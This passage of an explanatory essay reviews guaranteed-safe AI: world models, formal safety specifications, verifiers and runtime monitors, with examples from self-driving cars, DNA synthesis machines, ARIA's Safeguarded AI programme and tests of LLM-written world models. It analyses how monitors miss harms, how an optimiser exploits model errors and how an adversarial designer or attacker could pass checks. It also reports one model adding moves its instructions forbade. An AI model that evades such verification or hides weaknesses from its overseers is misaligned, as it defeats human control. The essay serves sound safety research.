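| R, requirement | Safety specification | The car hits nobody |

Despite its name, a "safety specification" corresponds to R, not S, because it describes what people want to be true in the world. The scheme is therefore more ambitious than most formal verification, which would prove only that the car's software sends the commands in S.

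Somebody also has to express R in symbols, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as an example. Each outcome gets a value from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default value representing what is normal there. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better one.

Suppose a medical AI system gives a patient a drug with an outcome worth 0.6, when another drug would have produced 0.9. The system harmed the patient if the default is 0.8 but not if it is 0.5, although the drugs and the patient are the same. The default could be the patient's condition on arrival, the average result at that hospital or the best care available anywhere. In an ordinary case, all three may lead to the same verdict, but they lead to different verdicts when a system can offer better care than any doctor, and "harm" splinters. Dalrymple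 and colleagues call this definition of harm a starting point.

### Degrees of rigour

They grade the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 4: models proved to follow from the laws of physics. 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
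| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No numerical guarantee | 6: automated tests that would cover every input if they ran for ever | 9: a reliable bound on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

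A project can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. At level 5 for the world model, a specification must hold in every possible world, so no mistake about the world can undermine it. "Prove theorem T" is a stable goal for the same reason. Few specifications about people could meet this requirement.

At Level 4 for the specification, a neural network determines what a term in the formula refers to. If the formula forbids hitting a *Person*, the network determines which patterns of light count as one, and the proof is only as good as that classification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it is sometimes easier to specify the whole system than its parts. For example, "the car touches nothing" is fairly easy to formalise, but nobody can write a formula for what counts as a picture of a pedestrian.

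### Living with a wrong model

No world model will be exactly right, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe several ways to allow for this. The verifier can check the policy against a whole set of models, so that the guarantee holds if any one of them is true. A model can also give bounds instead of predictions. For example, it can list everything a pedestrian might do, and the verifier can check every case.

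Suppose a pedestrian stands 4 metres from a car's lane, and the car can brake at 5 m/s². A model that predicts that pedestrians stay on the pavement would let the car pass at any speed. If the model only limits how fast a pedestrian can move, the car must be able to stop before the pedestrian could reach the lane.

| Fastest movement the model allows | Time to reach the lane | Highest speed the verifier permits |
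|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, a brisk walk | 2 seconds | 10 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 4 m/s, a run | 1 second | 5 m/s (18 km/h) |
| 8 m/s, a sprint | half a second | 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) |

A looser bound on what people might do is more likely to be true, but it makes the car less useful. If the bound allowed for anything they could do, the car would have to stay parked.

Another answer is to estimate how often the model is wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.6 per cent for an hour, 92 per cent for a day and about 7 per cent for a month. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then checking it again. This makes each proof easier, but the risks still accumulate over successive periods.

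The difficulty is finding ε. An error rate measured under ordinary conditions may not apply to a system that searches millions of plans for one that passes the model's check. Some of the best-looking plans will look good only because of errors in the model. Aletheia's correct answers to Erdős's problems were concentrated on misread or faulty statements for a similar reason.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out a dangerous plan must itself be able to predict the world well. This reply is insufficient because the system only has to predict what affects its own plan, whereas a world model used for verification has to cover every dangerous plan. Their stronger reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that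 others can dispute them.

### Harms that surprise nobody

A monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows. If the sensors report something the model rules out, a simpler backup system takes over. In a self-driving car, for example, the backup could pull over and stop. Such a monitor could have saved Mars Polar Lander, which received a false touchdown signal while it was still descending by parachute.

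A monitor of this kind detects only departures from the model's predictions, so it misses harms that cause none. Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply and has sensors at the treatment works for flow, chlorine and acidity. To save money, it stops adding phosphate, which appears in its model only as a cost. But phosphate keeps the lead in old household pipes from dissolving. The sensor readings still match the model's predictions while children in the older houses drink water containing lead. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a model is safe.

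Acting on a world model can also hide the model's mistakes. Suppose a hospital's standard treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and a new one would cure 90 per cent, but the world model predicts that the new one would cure only 40 per cent. The verifier correctly proves that, relative to the model, the standard treatment gives patients their best chance. The hospital then uses only the standard treatment, and 60 per cent of its patients recover, as the model predicted. The monitor therefore detects no error, even though about 30 more patients in every 100 would have recovered with the new treatment.

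Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse such traps using the Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. In this equilibrium, a system's beliefs are the ones that best fit the results of its own actions, and its actions are the best ones according to those beliefs. Fit is averaged over the actions the system takes, so a treatment it never gives has no weight, and any belief about it fits equally well. The hospital could escape by trying the new treatment on a few patients, but the verifier would reject this because the model predicts that those patients would do worse.

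Xu and colleagues would prefer to shape a system's possible beliefs so that unsafe actions can never look best to it. Doing so would require knowing which beliefs are false, which is the original problem.

Loose bounds make a guarantee more reliable, but they also make the monitor less sensitive, because fewer observations can contradict a model that allows more. A monitor's warning can also come too late to prevent harm. If a laboratory makes a dangerous virus from an order that the model wrongly classified as harmless, the monitor may not detect the error until someone is infected.

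### Synthetic DNA as a test

DNA synthesis has become the standard test case for verifying AI systems against a world model. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes terrorists who use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make its DNA. In the infrastructure the paper proposes, "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety", and AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

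Andrew Dickson, a critic writing in 2024, asked what such a proof would involve. Mathematicians prove things about symbols, so somebody would first have to represent the virus and the human body in symbols. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease may take years to develop. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

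Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, was equally critical in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thought the DNA proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He objected to guaranteed safe AI in general because its supporters now have to convince people that the world model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather they listed the dangers and asked directly how each might come about.

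Hatfield-Dodds also argued that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. This objection applies less to Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, since their verifier can check a network's output without examining its internals. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the networks with ordinary programs that do the same job, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs could compete.

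The complaint that verification moves the problem is accurate, but moving a problem can be worthwhile, as it is with unit checkers. It helps if the remaining problem is smaller than the original. That may be true for a driverless car, because the bounds on how cars brake and people walk fit on a page, but the problem that remains for "this DNA is safe for humans" includes most of biology.

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro defended a much narrower proposal for DNA. He agreed that nobody can yet tell in general whether a sequence is harmful, but said a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an official body. Sensors in the machine would detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similarly modest example, machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and a more ambitious one, in which an AI system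 verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below some bound.

The narrower version is feasible and would be an improvement on machines that make any sequence they are given. Its proof leaves out the biology and establishes only S, that the machine makes nothing but signed sequences. R, that nobody comes to harm, depends on the domain assumption that officials sign only harmless sequences. An attacker might get signatures for several harmless-looking fragments and join them afterwards, even though each machine behaved as its proof guaranteed.

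### From particles to people

Omohundro gave a more general answer to the claim that science lacks complete rules. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that the known laws of particle physics and gravity already cover everything in everyday life. These laws hold at energies up to at least 10¹¹ electronvolts, and breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the same fact for level 4 of their world models.

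A sceptic in the same discussion answered that the difficulty lies in moving between levels of description. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and choose them with the help of experiments. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the various kinds of ice. A participant who had worked on molecular simulations replied that the known laws would give the right freezing point with unlimited computing power, and that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out.

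These two positions are compatible, since one is about whether the laws are true and the other is about what anyone can derive from them. A proof needs the derivation. Dalrymple and colleagues require each coarse model to be a "sound abstraction" of the finer one, meaning it must allow everything the finer one allows. If a coarse model has a kettle warming by one to two degrees per second, no arrangement of its molecules may make it warm by three degrees per second. Physicists cannot prove this for every arrangement. They can prove only that exceptions are extremely unlikely, and even that requires assumptions about how molecules collide. Omohundro acknowledges that some steps from finer to coarser models have no general proof and would add them as axioms. This is reasonable for a kettle, because a century and a half of experiments support the axioms.

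One can sometimes prove a limit on a system's behaviour without simulating it in detail. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. Its energy E stays constant, so it can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, where k is the spring's stiffness. With 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres. This corrects Dickson's suggestion that only a complete simulation would do. But nobody knows of a quantity in biology that limits how dangerous a virus can be in the way energy limits the weight's movement.

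Even a complete derivation from physics would not yield the safety specification, because physics does not define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on what human cells are like. Scientists can measure the relevant properties of cells, but measurements alone cannot settle whether a drug harms a patient when it cures their disease but dulls their memory.

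### Systems designed for proof

Omohundro's other main reply is that engineers can design systems whose safety is provable instead of having to verify existing ones. Bridge builders already have precise rules about structures and materials, and bridges rarely fall. Those rules could be written in Lean, and an AI system that designed a bridge would have to supply a proof that it had followed them. Anyone could then check the design without trusting the designer.

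The sceptic replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could satisfy every rule and put the weakness somewhere the rules don't cover. The designer's good intentions are a domain assumption that nobody had needed to write down, and that assumption may not hold for an AI system. Omohundro accepted that current practice would fail against such a designer, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

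Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from some axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. A property without a proof therefore fails in at least one such structure, but that structure need not be the real world. For example, if the axioms for a bridge leave out what it is made of, nobody can prove that it will carry a lorry, even if the real bridge is made of steel and carries lorries every day.

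### What each kind of claim can bear

Much of the disagreement comes from using "safe" for different kinds of claims. The DNA machine with digital signatures involves at least three of them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it depends on | Strongest reasonable guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The program never starts a synthesis without a valid signature | The proof checker, the compiler and chips that behave as modelled | A proof that covers every input |
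| Physical system | The machine never makes unsigned DNA | The software, wiring and sensors, and limits on tampering | A bound on the chance of failure under stated conditions |
| Human welfare | Nobody comes to harm from the machine's DNA | All of these, and also biology, the signers' judgement and the customers' behaviour | Evidence and judgement, which people keep reviewing |

Proofs about software are very strong, as seL4 demonstrated, but they still depend on the hardware behaving as modelled. Omohundro himself mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. The chip's digital model rules this out, yet attackers have used Rowhammer to extract secret keys. Claims about software also become much weaker when they concern other people's systems. One programmer in the discussion pointed out that proving a program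 does what its owner wants is feasible, but proving it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a description of every database.

Any guarantee about the physical machine can only be probabilistic, and it is weaker against an attacker who is able to try repeatedly. If each attempt to fool the machine has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. Users also need to know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Dickson doubts that they can find this out without taking it apart, and would expect continuous inspections.

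A guarantee about welfare is possible where a physical limit can stand in for welfare. A proof that an insulin pump never exceeds a set dose protects patients, provided a doctor has set the dose correctly. No such limit exists for "this advice will not mislead anybody" or "this sequence will never hurt anybody", and a precise probability for either would mostly reflect the model builder's confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its priorities but describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct".

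### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

The largest practical test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has moved towards the top row of the table. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, began the programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It was meant to show that advanced AI could run things like power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

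In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition to select a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would soon have most of the abilities the programme needed. The programme would instead build better tools for those models to use. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

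In May 2026 Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, set out its revised aims in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available, so the programme would try to make society more resilient. It would begin with cybersecurity and move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improved. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand expert attackers, and expects AI to reduce the cost of the proofs.

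ARIA changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not because a world model had failed, so the change is not evidence that the original plan was impossible. However, ARIA now starts with the areas where models are most accurate and postpones the harder ones.

Ammann also acknowledges that as AI systems take on more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must examine carefully. The programme is therefore funding ways for people to find hidden assumptions and odd cases, and monitors that compare observations with the model. Ammann's list of unsolved problems includes Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in question. For models of climate or epidemics, the programme may have to check consistency instead of correctness. In 1985, Smith wanted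 "consistency", the more modest word, to be used for all program proofs.

One kind of specification in Ammann's plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for attainable utility, which had a similar one. For a car already travelling at speed, doing nothing means a crash, so even a reckless manoeuvre could meet the specification.

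### Turning intentions into specifications

If trust depends mainly on specifications, someone has to make sure they are right. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) reviews attempts to have AI systems translate a person's informal wishes into formal statements that a computer can check. Lahiri writes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's head.

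The instruction "Remove duplicates from this list" can be read in two ways. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would keep the first 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another would remove both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. The two readings give the same result for every list without repeats. Either is easy to formalise, and a program could be correctly proved to satisfy the reading that the user didn't intend.

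Tests can still reveal some bad specifications before anyone writes the program. Lahiri asks whether a specification accepts right answers (soundness) and rejects wrong ones (completeness). An AI model had specified a program for finding the common elements of two lists by requiring that everything in the result appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3, but the specification also accepts 2 alone.

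| Result | Right? | Original specification | With "everything in both lists appears in the result" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification is sound on this test but rejects only two of the four wrong answers, and a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check of this kind found the fault the experts had missed.

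A system called TiCoder relies on the user's feedback instead. It generates several programs from one request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and shows the user a possible output to accept or reject. The system in Armstrong's warehouse could do the same with several meanings of "red". In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. However, this method can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share, because it doesn't make their outputs differ.

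Other results in Lahiri's review are mixed. AI-written specifications caught one in eight real bugs collected from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. In network software, where published standards already describe the data in detail, another system produced verified programs for reading 20 standard formats. Much of this work used models far weaker than today's. But *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which tested five leading models on code from real projects, still found a large gap between how often their specifications were correct and how often they were complete. The gap was wider for complex code and code that depended on other parts of the project.

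### World models written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that AI will write the world models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how well five language models do this. Each language model made three attempts at each of nine simple games with known rules, producing 135 world models in total. Each attempt had to specify the players, the possible situations, the moves and their probabilities in a form that a planning program could use.

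An automatic consistency check passed 134 of the game models, but only 28 matched the correct model of the game. The most common faults were extra situations, extra moves and the wrong number of endings. In one game with two permitted bids, Claude Opus 5 introduced bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the instructions forbade invented amounts, and its model grew to 101 situations. A verifier could prove that a strategy is safe in that model, but the proof would not apply to the actual game.

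Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the scoring also penalises a model that is merely more detailed than the reference. Djaffal and colleagues turned off the language models' step-by-step reasoning for this test, which probably lowered the scores. They also did not measure how much the errors affected plans. Still, all 135 models passed a separate checklist of required elements, so neither automatic check distinguished the right games from the wrong ones.

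In more open-ended situations, such as dividing scarce resources among people with different needs, four of the five language models instead included too little, only about 20 to 40 per cent of the content the researchers expected. This mistake is worse for safety than including too much, because if the world model leaves someone out, harming that person does not count as violating the specification.
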